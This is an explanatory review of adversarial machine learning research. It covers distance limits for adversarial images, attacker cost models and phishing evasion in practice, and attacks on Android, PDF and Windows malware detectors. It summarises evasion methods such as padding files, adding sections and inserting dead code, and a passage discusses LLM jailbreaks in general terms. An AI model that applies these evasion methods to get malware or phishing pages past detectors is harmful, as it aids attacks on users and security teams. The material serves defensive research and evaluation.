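The obvious distance formulas have not solved the problem, though a better one might. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several distances against people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. None matched, including a popular measure of structural similarity and distances computed inside a neural network. The ℓ3 distance came closest, but even that varied a lot from image to image.

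### Small changes that alter the right answer

A limit can also be so loose that it includes images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A classifier that still labels the image "3" passes the usual robustness test even though the label is now wrong.

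Tramèr and colleagues made such images from 100 handwritten digits and counted an attempt as successful if at least about 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. Their automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. Altering the images by hand succeeded for 88% with the 0.4 limit.

They then tested the images on a classifier with a *certificate*, a proof that its prediction cannot change within a stated limit. For 87% of ordinary test digits, the proof guaranteed the correct label against any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the new images, which stayed within the same limit, the classifier's label matched the one people gave only 60% of the time for the automated alterations and 12% for the manual ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same on images where the prediction should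 have changed.

Choosing a different limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the nearest image that shows a different digit is at distance 10, while a harmless distortion of the original digit is at distance 15. A classifier trained to resist changes up to 8 may still misread the distortion. If the limit is raised to 15, the classifier has to label the image at distance 10 as the original digit, which is wrong.

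To avoid this, a distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone with such a distance could correctly label any new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

These experiments used simple black-and-white digits, for which researchers commonly test limits of 0.3 or more, about ten times 8/255. The results don't show that an 8/255 change can turn a cat into a dog. Tramèr and colleagues expect other image tasks to face the same trade-off once classifiers can resist larger changes.

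### Limits based on the attacker's costs

A spammer cares less about how an email looks than about how well it sells. Lowd and Meek's cost function, which an earlier section described as a weighted sum of changes, expresses this directly:

cost(x′) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

Here x is the ideal sales pitch and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the ℓ1 distance. Lowd and Meek expected removing the product's name to cost more than removing most other words, which unequal values of aᵢ can represent.

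Giving changes different weights can alter which attack is best. In the six-word filter from the previous section, the spammer needed to lower a score of 3.3 to below zero, and the shortest way was to remove "free" and add "meeting". Suppose that removing a sales word counts as 3, because it weakens the pitch, and adding an innocent word counts as 1. Those two changes now add up to 4. Adding "meeting", "regards" and "agenda" adds up to only 3 and lowers the score by 3.5, so the best attack now makes three changes instead of two.

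The prices also change the advice to the designer. If features can vary continuously, the earlier ℓ1 result for linear classifiers still holds once each weight wᵢ is divided by its price aᵢ. With a budget of C, the largest possible drop in the score is

C · max(|wᵢ|/aᵢ)

The capped weights in the Android experiment protected all features equally. A designer who knows how hard each feature is to change can accept a large weight on one that is hard to change.

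The right weight for each feature change is hard to determine. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that assuming a known cost function is an idealisation, and their experiment gave every word the same weight. A sum over separate features also fails to account for substitutions. Replacing a word with a synonym counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, even if the sales pitch is just as good afterwards. Later models allow for this by giving such a swap a lower weight.

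Much of the later research on attacks measures cost by counting queries, the trial inputs an attacker sends to the classifier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for more realistic measures of cost in 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three papers gave a cost in money, which covered just expenses, and none counted the attacker's labour.

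A 2021 contest shows why labour matters. Participants had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A criminal who values time more than a few hundred queries might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

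Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, in *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, propose counting manipulations as well as queries. This would bring back something like Lowd and Meek's measure, alongside a measure of the effort needed to find the attack. Attacks that require few resources are worth testing separately in any case. *SpacePhish* (2022) takes the view that real attackers try to evade a detector only if it is profitable, so worst-case attacks are the exception. It reports that realistic changes to phishing pages that required few resources still worsened detection by 3 to 10%.

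### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence that real attackers use the methods in the research literature. They found no incident that involved gradients or the kind of optimised inputs described in the previous section. This is weak evidence by itself, since a victim might never notice a successful evasion, let alone report it.

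Their better evidence came from a cybersecurity company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the others and found decades-old tricks.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, later worked with 100 of these pages. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of them, cropped images in 20, left out the logo in 13 and stretched it in 11. Another eight had patterned backgrounds. Yuan and colleagues say the detector missed the 9,000 pages, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues describe them as uncertain cases sent for review, so it is unclear how many would have reached victims.

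Yuan and colleagues also tested whether such pages still fool people. They showed screenshots to 470 participants. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, each mixed with legitimate pages. Of four alterations made in the laboratory, three fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did. Participants noticed the fourth, added typing errors, more. They tended to overlook a new background image, but a pixel distance would rank it as a larger change than the typing errors because it alters far more of the screen.

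Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The phishers evidently didn't keep their changes invisible, and may not have needed to. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so distracted people at home would probably recognise fewer of the pages.

The surrounding system can limit attackers more than the model does. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. An attacker has to get through every layer and doesn't learn the result immediately. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, which sent huge numbers of trial messages, would have trouble with such a system long before the number of changed words became a problem.

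Newer studies of phishing report similar behaviour. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) identifies 13 kinds of manipulation in real phishing pages, with logos, pop-ups and login forms among the main targets. *TraceScope* (2026) describes phishers who use generic "security update" pages with no logo. Detectors that look for logos caught between 0 and about 12% of these pages, while a system that also examined the page's behaviour caught 56%. Other attackers put their scams on Google Forms, where the web address belongs to a trusted company. A tester has no sensible way to measure the distance between such a scam and an original page.

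The evidence comes mostly from phishing, and it does not prove that nobody uses gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats their conclusion without adding new cases.

Observation is also more useful for identifying the kinds of change to expect than for deciding how large d_max should be, and it covers only past attacks. Phishers who can get past a detector by cropping a logo have no reason to try anything harder, but they might if the detector improved.

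### Are real attackers confined to a small ball?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already questioned whether small changes were the right thing to study. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may alter it within a small ℓp ball. Many of these papers presented resistance to such changes as security. Gilmer and colleagues asked what a real attacker would have to preserve, and looked for a convincing example of each kind of constraint.

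| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam or malware |
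| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In most of these cases, the attacker would benefit from an undetectable change but does not need one. People watching an illegal stream will tolerate odd cropping, and they want the attacker to succeed. The assumption that the attacker starts from a random input is often just as unrealistic. Spammers who put their advertisements in images design the whole image to evade the filter, and malware authors can choose any program that does what they want.

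The best-known example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even if its classifier can withstand subtle alterations.

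Gilmer and colleagues backed this up with an experiment on handwritten digits. The strongest defence at the time, by Madry and colleagues, had withstood many attempts to break it within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read. The defended classifier got every attacked image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, causing an error after a median of six tries.

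The criticism applies much less to the spam research in the earlier sections. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some of the older work, including a spam study that limited the number of changed words and gave a realistic reason for the limit. They are more critical of malware defences that limit changes to a feature vector, because malware authors have no reason to respect that limit.

### The case for the ball as a test

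According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the ball as a standard measure intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not as a description of real attackers. They hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. The ball's main advantage is that if no change within its limit can alter what an image shows, every point in it has the same label as the original, so a program can check millions of points without asking a person to label them. Ian Goodfellow, who was one of those researchers and also co-wrote the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, added a note to it defending work on small changes as basic research that may later help with security.

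*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to study the problem. Changes that barely affect people can reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of guessing, even on tasks where it normally does better than people. Resistance to such changes therefore measures progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture.

A precise test also makes false claims easier to expose. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than reported. They reasonably treat this as a sign of how hard the measure is to compute, but the later researchers could refute the defences only because both sides had agreed on what counted as an attack.

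Solutions have carried over to other attacks less well than hoped. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences essentially train on the test itself and seem not to help against other attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) likewise notes that classifiers hardened against changes within an ℓ∞ ball still fail on slightly rotated or shifted images. The ball is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but doing well on it is poor evidence that a product is secure.

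### The current image scores

RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at the 8/255 limit with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest of these attacks. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a top score of 71.1%, for a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues, ahead of 66.1% for a 2021 model. The list has only three entries, so the current record is probably higher.

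A score of 71.1% means that the attacks succeeded, or the classifier was already wrong, on nearly three images in ten. The images are thumbnails with only ten possible labels, and the changes are at most 3% of the colour range. The best listed classifier is still far from solving this version of the problem, although it is one of the simplest and researchers have worked on it for years.

Even within the ball, the score may be too high, because a better attack could lower it. RobustBench therefore invites researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular models. The score also doesn't measure robustness to rotations, larger changes or images made from scratch, and it can't be converted into how many word changes a spam filter would withstand.

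Whether a hardened classifier is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs are attacks, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error on attacked inputs

Hardening usually raises a classifier's error on ordinary inputs and lowers its error on attacked ones. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened image classifier was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of exactly the kind it was trained to resist.

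### Why language models have no comparable limit

Every distance-based limit needs a starting point. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks on large language models usually lack one. It considers jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

For an image classifier, the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack, because the label should change. Researchers keep the altered image close to the original so that the original label still applies. A language model, however, should never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. An attacker therefore has no original prompt to stay close to, and a short distance from one would have no particular meaning.

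As a result, researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt. Successful prompts have used role play, apparent nonsense and very long inputs, which have little in common that a single distance could measure. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. Retraining would make a test of an image classifier pointless, because the attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate.

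Without a limit, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model produces harmful content, but the attacker already had it. Rando and colleagues regard the ℓp ball as a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness for image classifiers. They consider it useful because it allowed numerical comparisons between methods, and they see no equivalent for jailbreaks. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits suggest that the test is necessary only while the ball is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

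Spam has some of the same difficulty, since a filter should block an advertisement however it is worded. Lowd and Meek could still measure a distance because they assumed the spammer had an ideal sales pitch and wanted to preserve it. Someone attempting a jailbreak usually cares about getting the answer, not about how the question is worded. Limits on the number of attempts or on the attacker's spending would still make sense, because neither depends on a starting point.

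## How do constraints on real objects differ from limits on feature vectors?

A distance bound limits changes to a feature vector, but an attacker has to send an actual file or message. Suppose a filter uses only two features, the number of times "meeting" occurs in a message and the total number of words. A two-word message without "meeting" has the vector (0, 2). An attack that works directly on vectors might produce (3, 2), which is at an ℓ1 distance of 3, but no two-word message can contain "meeting" three times. A box constraint doesn't exclude this vector, because it limits each feature separately and 3 and 2 are both ordinary values for their features.

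The vector (1, 2) does belong to real messages, but the spammer can't reach it just by adding a word, since that gives (1, 3). The spammer also has to remove one of the two original words, and if that word was the name of the product, the message is useless.

### From a vector back to an object

A feature mapping φ turns a real object z into a vector x = φ(z). An attack on vectors produces some x′, and the attacker then has to find an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′, which is called the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. It is hard because φ usually has no inverse. Many objects can share a vector, as the two messages about watches did, and some vectors don't correspond to any object.

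Gradient descent doesn't solve this problem, because the gradient of g shows which features to change but not which edit to the file would change them. Using gradients to find that edit would require φ to be differentiable, and for programs it isn't, because a program either calls a function or doesn't. The problem mostly doesn't arise for images, since an attacker can set each pixel separately.

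*On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) gives examples from systems that identify programmers by the style of their source code. Renaming a function means renaming it everywhere the program uses it, which changes several word counts and several features that describe the code's structure. The same kind of edit, such as rewriting a loop, can also change different features in different places, because the features depend on the surrounding code.

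Sometimes the mapping makes the features depend on each other. Many systems rescale each vector to length 1, so that long documents don't look different just because they are long. Word counts of 3 and 4 then become 0.6 and 0.8. If the attacker adds one more copy of the first word, the counts are 4 and 4 and both features become 0.71, so the second feature changes even though the count of the second word doesn't.

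An attacker who ignores these constraints may produce something unusable. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) warns that turning an altered vector back into an Android app can produce an app that doesn't work. Windows malware poses the same difficulty. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that the changed file must keep its format, still run and still do harm.

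### Four constraints on a real edit

In 2020, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues proposed a general framework for attacks on real objects, which Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) extended in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The attacker applies a sequence of edits T to an object z to produce a new object T(z). T(z) must meet four constraints, which together define the validity requirement. The framework sets no limit on how far the feature vector moves.

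*Available transformations* are the edits that the attacker can make. In a digital image, for example, the attacker can change pixel values only to whole numbers from 0 to 255. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT* that adding a feature to an Android app means adding the corresponding code, while removing one may break something the malware needs. They also criticize researchers for often introducing new edits and a new way of choosing among them in the same paper, which makes it unclear whether a new attack does better because of the edits or the way it chooses them.

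*Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what it did before the change. In the framework, T(z) must give the same result as z on every test in an automated set. For malicious PDF files, researchers have opened the changed file in an isolated test system and checked that it still produced the malicious network activity. Such tests detect only differences in the behavior they measure. Quiring points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the alternative is to use only edits that should preserve behavior by design, such as replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one.

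*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. In one attack on face recognition, the attacker wore glasses with a printed pattern, and the researchers kept the colour transitions smooth so that the frames would look ordinary. Formally, each inspection returns 1 for plausible or 0 for implausible, but a person has to make that judgement, and people may disagree. How much plausibility matters depends on who is looking. The phishers in the previous section made changes that people could see. Malware is already suspicious, and Quiring suggests that its plausibility can mean that the edits raise no further suspicion.

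*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attacker's changes survive whatever the defender does to the object before classifying it. For example, if an attacker made malware look harmless by adding code that can never run, a program-analysis tool might delete that code. The formal condition is A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A that the attacker expects, so preprocessing must leave the modified object T(z) unchanged. This is stricter than necessary, because an attack only needs the classifier's mistake to survive. Compressing a photograph usually alters it slightly, so even an untouched photograph could fail the test. The extended version of the framework replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts", which shifts the emphasis to leaving no telltale traces.

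Quiring's fifth constraint is that an attack should not depend on a *semantic gap*, which is a difference between what the detector reads and what the real application uses. For example, PDF readers ignore the space between two parts of some PDF files, but a detector's feature mapping includes it, so an attacker can fill it with anything without affecting the document. Quiring recommends this constraint and robustness to preprocessing, and treats the other three as mandatory. The distinction makes sense, because an attack that exploits a semantic gap works until the defender closes it.

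In this framework, the distance bound on images is a proxy for preserved semantics and plausibility. Researchers usually have no automated test of what an image means, so they limit the distance and assume that the picture still shows the same thing and looks natural. Distance is a poor proxy for programs, because changing a single instruction can break a program, while adding a large block of unused code may not affect its behavior.

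### Side-effect features

A real edit often changes more than the attacker intended. To add a call to some Android function, for instance, the attacker may also have to add valid inputs for the call and other code on which it depends. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes *side-effect features*. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

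For a linear classifier, the score changes by w·δ + w·η. The six-word spam filter from earlier gives a spam message containing "prize" and "click" a score of 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.3. Adding "meeting" would lower the score to −0.5, enough to pass. But a lone "meeting" at the end of an advertisement looks odd, so the spammer writes "Book a free meeting". This also adds "free", which raises the score by 2.0 to 1.5, higher than the original message's score. If the spammer had instead written "Regards, and see you at the meeting", the side effect of adding "regards" would have lowered the score further, to −1.6.

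Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to the projection step in gradient descent. In this case, the attacker has to get back to a vector that a real object can have. The set of all working programs is harder to define than a ball or a box, so the attacker has to make an edit and observe the result. The same edit may also have different side effects in another program.

If a feature-space attack finds the lowest score among all vectors that satisfy the feature-space constraints, no valid object can score lower. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary gives no such limit, and side effects may move the real object's score further past the boundary or back across it. This is another reason to aim for a score well below zero.

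Some edits cause more troublesome side effects than others. *PAD* (2023), a paper on detecting attacked malware, reports that in preliminary experiments side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of the Drebin features. Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance. But Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, found that for small edits to Android apps, simple string matching could predict which Drebin features would change. The difficulty of predicting side effects seems to come largely from adding big blocks of code and their dependencies.

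### When does a real attack exist?

The framework includes two theorems about when an attack is possible. One gives a necessary condition, and the other gives a sufficient condition that is much stronger.

An attack using a valid object is possible only if a feature-space attack exists. The classifier's output depends only on an object's feature vector, so if a valid object evades the classifier, its vector does too. That vector also satisfies the feature-space constraints, because they allow every vector a valid object can have. So if no allowed vector evades the classifier, no valid object does either.

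A tester can use this to rule out attacks without building any objects. In the earlier example, the spammer could only add words to the original email, and the filter did not have "agenda" in its vocabulary. The lowest score that any such email could get was 0.4.

The theorem fails if the feature-space constraints exclude vectors that real objects can have, as a small ball often does. For example, a proof that no vector within a distance of 2 evades a malware detector does not cover an app that still works after its vector moves a distance of 20. The proof would rule out evasion in practice only if some real restriction kept the attacker inside the ball.

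The sufficient condition for an attack on real objects is that a feature-space attack exists and that, for every allowed change to the vector, the attacker knows a valid edit that produces exactly that change. The attacker can then build the successful vector feature by feature, with no side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues give images as an example, since an attacker can change any pixel without affecting the others.

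This condition is much stronger than an attacker needs, because one valid object that evades the classifier is enough, even if the attacker couldn't produce all the other vectors. The theorems don't settle cases between the two conditions, such as when a feature-space attack exists but the attacker can change only some of the features, or can change them only in certain combinations. An attacker who can set a few features exactly may search among those alone. Otherwise, the only way to find out whether an attack is possible is to try it, as Pierazzi and colleagues did with Android malware.

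### The Android experiment

The researchers collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They used two-thirds for training and the rest for testing, and split the apps at random rather than by date to avoid confusing the effect of their attack with the effect of newer malware.

The researchers attacked Drebin, which uses an ordinary linear SVM, and Sec-SVM, the version with capped weights described earlier. Before any attack, Drebin detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and missed about 10%, while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 and missed about 31%. Part of this gap came from minor difficulties in training Sec-SVM. The researchers attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had caught.

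The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add code taken from harmless apps. The attacker wrapped this code in conditions meant to keep it from ever running, so that the malware would behave as before. The attacker also avoided adding too many permissions and added none that Android classifies as dangerous. In one version of the attack, the app only had to cross the decision boundary, while in the other it had to reach a score typical of harmless apps.

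| Detector | Score the attacker aimed for | Apps built without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Just below zero | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | Typical of harmless apps | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below zero | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Typical of harmless apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps that the code-editing tool failed to build. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded for 73% to 90% of the apps. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the build failures to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker might fix.

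Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and at most about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more of its 10,000 features, as its designers intended. The size and other general statistics of the changed apps mostly stayed within the range of harmless apps and differed little between the two detectors.

### A second look at the changed apps

The researchers checked the apps by installing and starting them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They acknowledged that this check could not cover everything an app does. Scano and colleagues later tested the attack more thoroughly and got much worse results.

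They chose 100 malicious apps and ran the original attack code. It built only 4 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, because two of its components were incompatible. The 4 apps installed, but none ran. After the team fixed the incompatibility, the attack evaded both detectors every time and all 100 apps installed. But when they ran 50 of the apps on a real phone, all 50 failed, because the attack had added pieces of Android's own code that the phone rejected as the apps started.

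After a further repair, all 50 apps ran. Scano and colleagues then recorded which sensitive Android functions each app called and compared the records with those of the original malware. Their table shows that 32 of the 50 apps kept their behaviour, although their text gives 38. The conditions meant to stop the added code from running could still affect what the app did.

Scano and colleagues were testing a rival to their own attack, and four of the eight had helped design Sec-SVM. Some of the failures may also have other causes: the phone ran Android 11, which may have been stricter than the emulator used in 2020, and a working app can skip a function call in a four-minute test. Even so, an app that crashes on starting does no harm. The 2020 experiment shows that an attacker can evade Drebin and Sec-SVM by adding real code, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting apps were working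 malware. The framework's "semantics" requirement is only as strict as the tests used to check it.

### Does distance in feature space still matter?

Sec-SVM's designers measured its security by the number of features an attacker had to change. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that this measure overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gives, because an attacker who edits real apps has no particular reason to keep the number small. One block of harmless code can add many features, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM looked no more unusual than those that evaded Drebin.

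The success rates alone can't support this. The attacker in the experiment could make any number of changes, and as the first section explained, a test without limits can't rank detectors. Both detectors would score zero even if one took ten times as much work to evade. Sec-SVM did seem to make the attack harder. The share of apps that the tool failed to build rose from 10.5% to 19.6% for the weaker version of the attack, and from 15% to 26.7% for the stronger one. The two groups of apps were not identical, but adding more code may well have given the tool more chances to fail.

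Scano and colleagues provide better evidence by counting the features that actually changed. They compared the repaired attack with their own, which makes small, precise edits, and with an attack that only alters the vector.

| Attack | Average features changed, Drebin | Average features changed, Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the vector directly | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Small edits to real apps | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
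| Adding blocks of code, estimated beforehand | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Adding blocks of code, measured afterwards | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The claim is well supported for the attacker who adds blocks of code. Sec-SVM should have required 2.7 times as many changes as the other detector, but the unplanned side effects were so large for both that the real ratio was only 1.3. The roughly 20 feature changes also corresponded to an average of 913.5 changed components in the app, so the feature count was a poor measure of how much the attacker had altered the app.

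The claim does not hold for every attacker. With small edits, the real attack needed exactly as many feature changes as the feature-space attack, and Sec-SVM still required about six times as many as Drebin. The apps modified this way also worked more often, with 46 of 50 keeping their behaviour. Counting changed features can therefore be a fair way to measure effort when each edit changes about one feature, but it can mislead when each edit changes dozens. The tester has to know which transformations are available to tell which case applies.

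This suggests counting edits instead of features. Scano and colleagues formulate the attack this way, limiting the number of edits to the app but not how far the feature vector moves. A tester could plot a security evaluation curve against the number of edits, much as spam researchers plotted detection against the number of changed words. The edits may still need different weights, as in Lowd and Meek's cost function, since adding an entire library takes more work than renaming a component. McFadden and colleagues' complaint applies here too, because two curves are comparable only if both attackers could choose from the same edits.

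## What must stay intact for a changed program to run?

After a malicious program is changed, the operating system may refuse to load it, it may load and then crash, or it may run normally but no longer do any harm. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) calls keeping the full malicious function the strongest and most realistic requirement for changed Windows malware. But many parts of a typical program file don't affect what the program does, and attackers can often evade a detector by changing only those parts.

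### What the computer needs from the file

A Windows program file begins with headers that describe how to place the rest of the file in memory. The headers include a table of the file's *sections*, which hold its code and data. The last section may be followed by more bytes, which Windows does not load.

Only some parts of a Windows program file must stay intact for the program to run. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes a header left over from DOS, Microsoft's older operating system. Modern Windows uses only two values in this header, one that identifies the file type and one that gives the position of the main header. If either is wrong, the program won't start, but the header's other bytes can change without effect. Section names and the filler bytes that compilers leave between sections can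 also change without effect.

The code is much more fragile. Instructions often refer to each other by position, so inserting a single byte among them can make the program jump to the wrong place. Changing where execution starts is also risky. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) notes that Windows may load the program at an address the change didn't allow for, which can make it crash.

The malicious behaviour also depends on the victim's software. A malicious PDF usually exploits a flaw in a particular PDF reader, sometimes in a single version, and may do nothing in others. A working attack can therefore look broken if the test computer has the wrong reader.

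### Why attackers prefer to add

It is often hard to tell which parts of a file a program needs, so removing anything is risky. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Android apps, which must list the permissions they use; removing one from the list causes an error when the app runs. Adding content is safer, because the program can usually ignore it.

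Many studies therefore let the attacker add content but not remove any. If every feature counts something in the file or records whether it is present, no feature can fall. This gives the one-way box constraint described earlier:

x′ ≥ x for every feature

Adding content can still lower other kinds of feature. One of the detectors that Demetrio and colleagues attacked measures each byte value's share of the file. If 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, their share is 0.2, and adding 1,000 non-zero bytes halves it to 0.1. A tester who applies the rule to shares or averages would wrongly exclude changes that the attacker can make.

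### What attackers can change in a PDF file

A PDF file consists mainly of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, arranged in a tree. A table near the end records where each object is. According to *PDF-Malware* (Fleury, Dubrunquez and Alouani, 2021), most PDF readers can find the objects even if the table is wrong.

Fleury and colleagues evaded their own neural network more than 98% of the time by adding objects to malicious files until the object counts resembled those of ordinary documents. Capping every feature at 1, so that it recorded only whether a kind of object was present, blocked this attack completely.

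An earlier experiment, reported in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), showed that neither the add-only rule nor such a cap is a reliable limit. A search program randomly inserted, deleted and replaced objects in 500 malicious PDF files. It ran each changed file in a *sandbox*, an isolated test system that records behaviour, and discarded those that no longer made the original network requests. It then made further changes to the remaining files that the detector scored as least suspicious.

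They attacked two detectors, a re-implemented version of PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate is a random forest with 135 features, such as the number and position of objects. Hidost is a nonlinear SVM whose features record whether each of 6,087 paths through the object tree is present, so no feature can exceed 1. Hidost had seemed very robust in Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 test.

For all 500 files, the search found working variants that evaded each detector. This took less than six days for PDFrate and about two days for Hidost on one desktop computer. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them, and 2,077 did both. A test limited to additions would have excluded 73% of these variants, although a search under that limit might have found others.

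In 63% of the variants that evaded PDFrate, the count of a keyword associated with scripts had fallen. The PDF reader ran the scripts without this keyword, which was surprising because malicious PDF files rely heavily on scripts.

The 100% success rate applies to a selected group of files. Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 malicious files, of which only 1,414 showed network activity in their sandbox. Further checks reduced these to 1,384, and Hidost detected only 502 of them, so it performed poorly on this collection even before the attack. The files also exploited old flaws in a single PDF reader. The experiment is still good evidence against the add-only rule, because the sandbox confirmed that the files kept their malicious network behaviour after the removals.

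### How much to add to a Windows program

Demetrio and colleagues studied how evasion depends on the amount of added content. Their attack copied material from harmless programs and placed it either at the end of the malicious file, which they call padding, or in new sections. The program never executes this material. Instead of a fixed limit on size, the attacker had to pay for each byte:

minimise f(T(z)) + λ × (number of bytes added)

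Here z is the original file, T(z) is the changed file, and f is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious files. A larger λ means a larger penalty for each byte.

The attacks on two detectors, GBDT and MalConv, used 500 malicious programs, with about 500 trial files allowed for each program. GBDT combines decision trees and uses 2,381 features, while MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Without an attack, GBDT detected 95% of the malware in a larger collection and MalConv detected 69%, with thresholds that flagged just under 4% of harmless programs. The table gives the share of malware still detected under attack and the average amount added.

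| Cost of size | GBDT, padding | GBDT, new sections | MalConv, padding | MalConv, new sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (λ = 10⁻³) | 52%, 302 KB | 57%, 356 KB | 63%, 298 KB | 39%, 359 KB |
| Medium (λ = 10⁻⁶) | 33%, 413 KB | 22%, 643 KB | 6%, 511 KB | 10%, 487 KB |
| Low (λ = 10⁻⁹) | 28%, 941 KB | 14%, 1,227 KB | 6%, 927 KB | 4%, 935 KB |

Padding of about 300 KB barely affected MalConv, but about 500 KB was enough to evade it almost every time, and adding more did not help further. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) describes similar diminishing returns in another attack on MalConv. GBDT held up better, and new sections affected it more than padding did because they changed more of its features.

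The effect of an attack depends on the content the attacker adds as well as the amount. Random bytes had little effect on either detector, but they did reduce detection by commercial antivirus programs. On average, 46.6 of the roughly 70 programs on VirusTotal, an online scanning service, detected the original malware. The attack with new sections reduced this to 34.5. Adding 50 KB of random bytes reduced it to 40.8, so nearly half of the drop was possible without imitating harmless programs.

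*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) also found large differences between kinds of added content. Adding two sections from harmless programs let 39.0% of malicious files evade the attacker's surrogate detector and made the files 392 KB larger on average. Adding two entries to the list of outside functions the program uses let only 2.9% evade it and made the files 75 KB larger on average. Adding eight of each raised the evasion rate to 50.8%.

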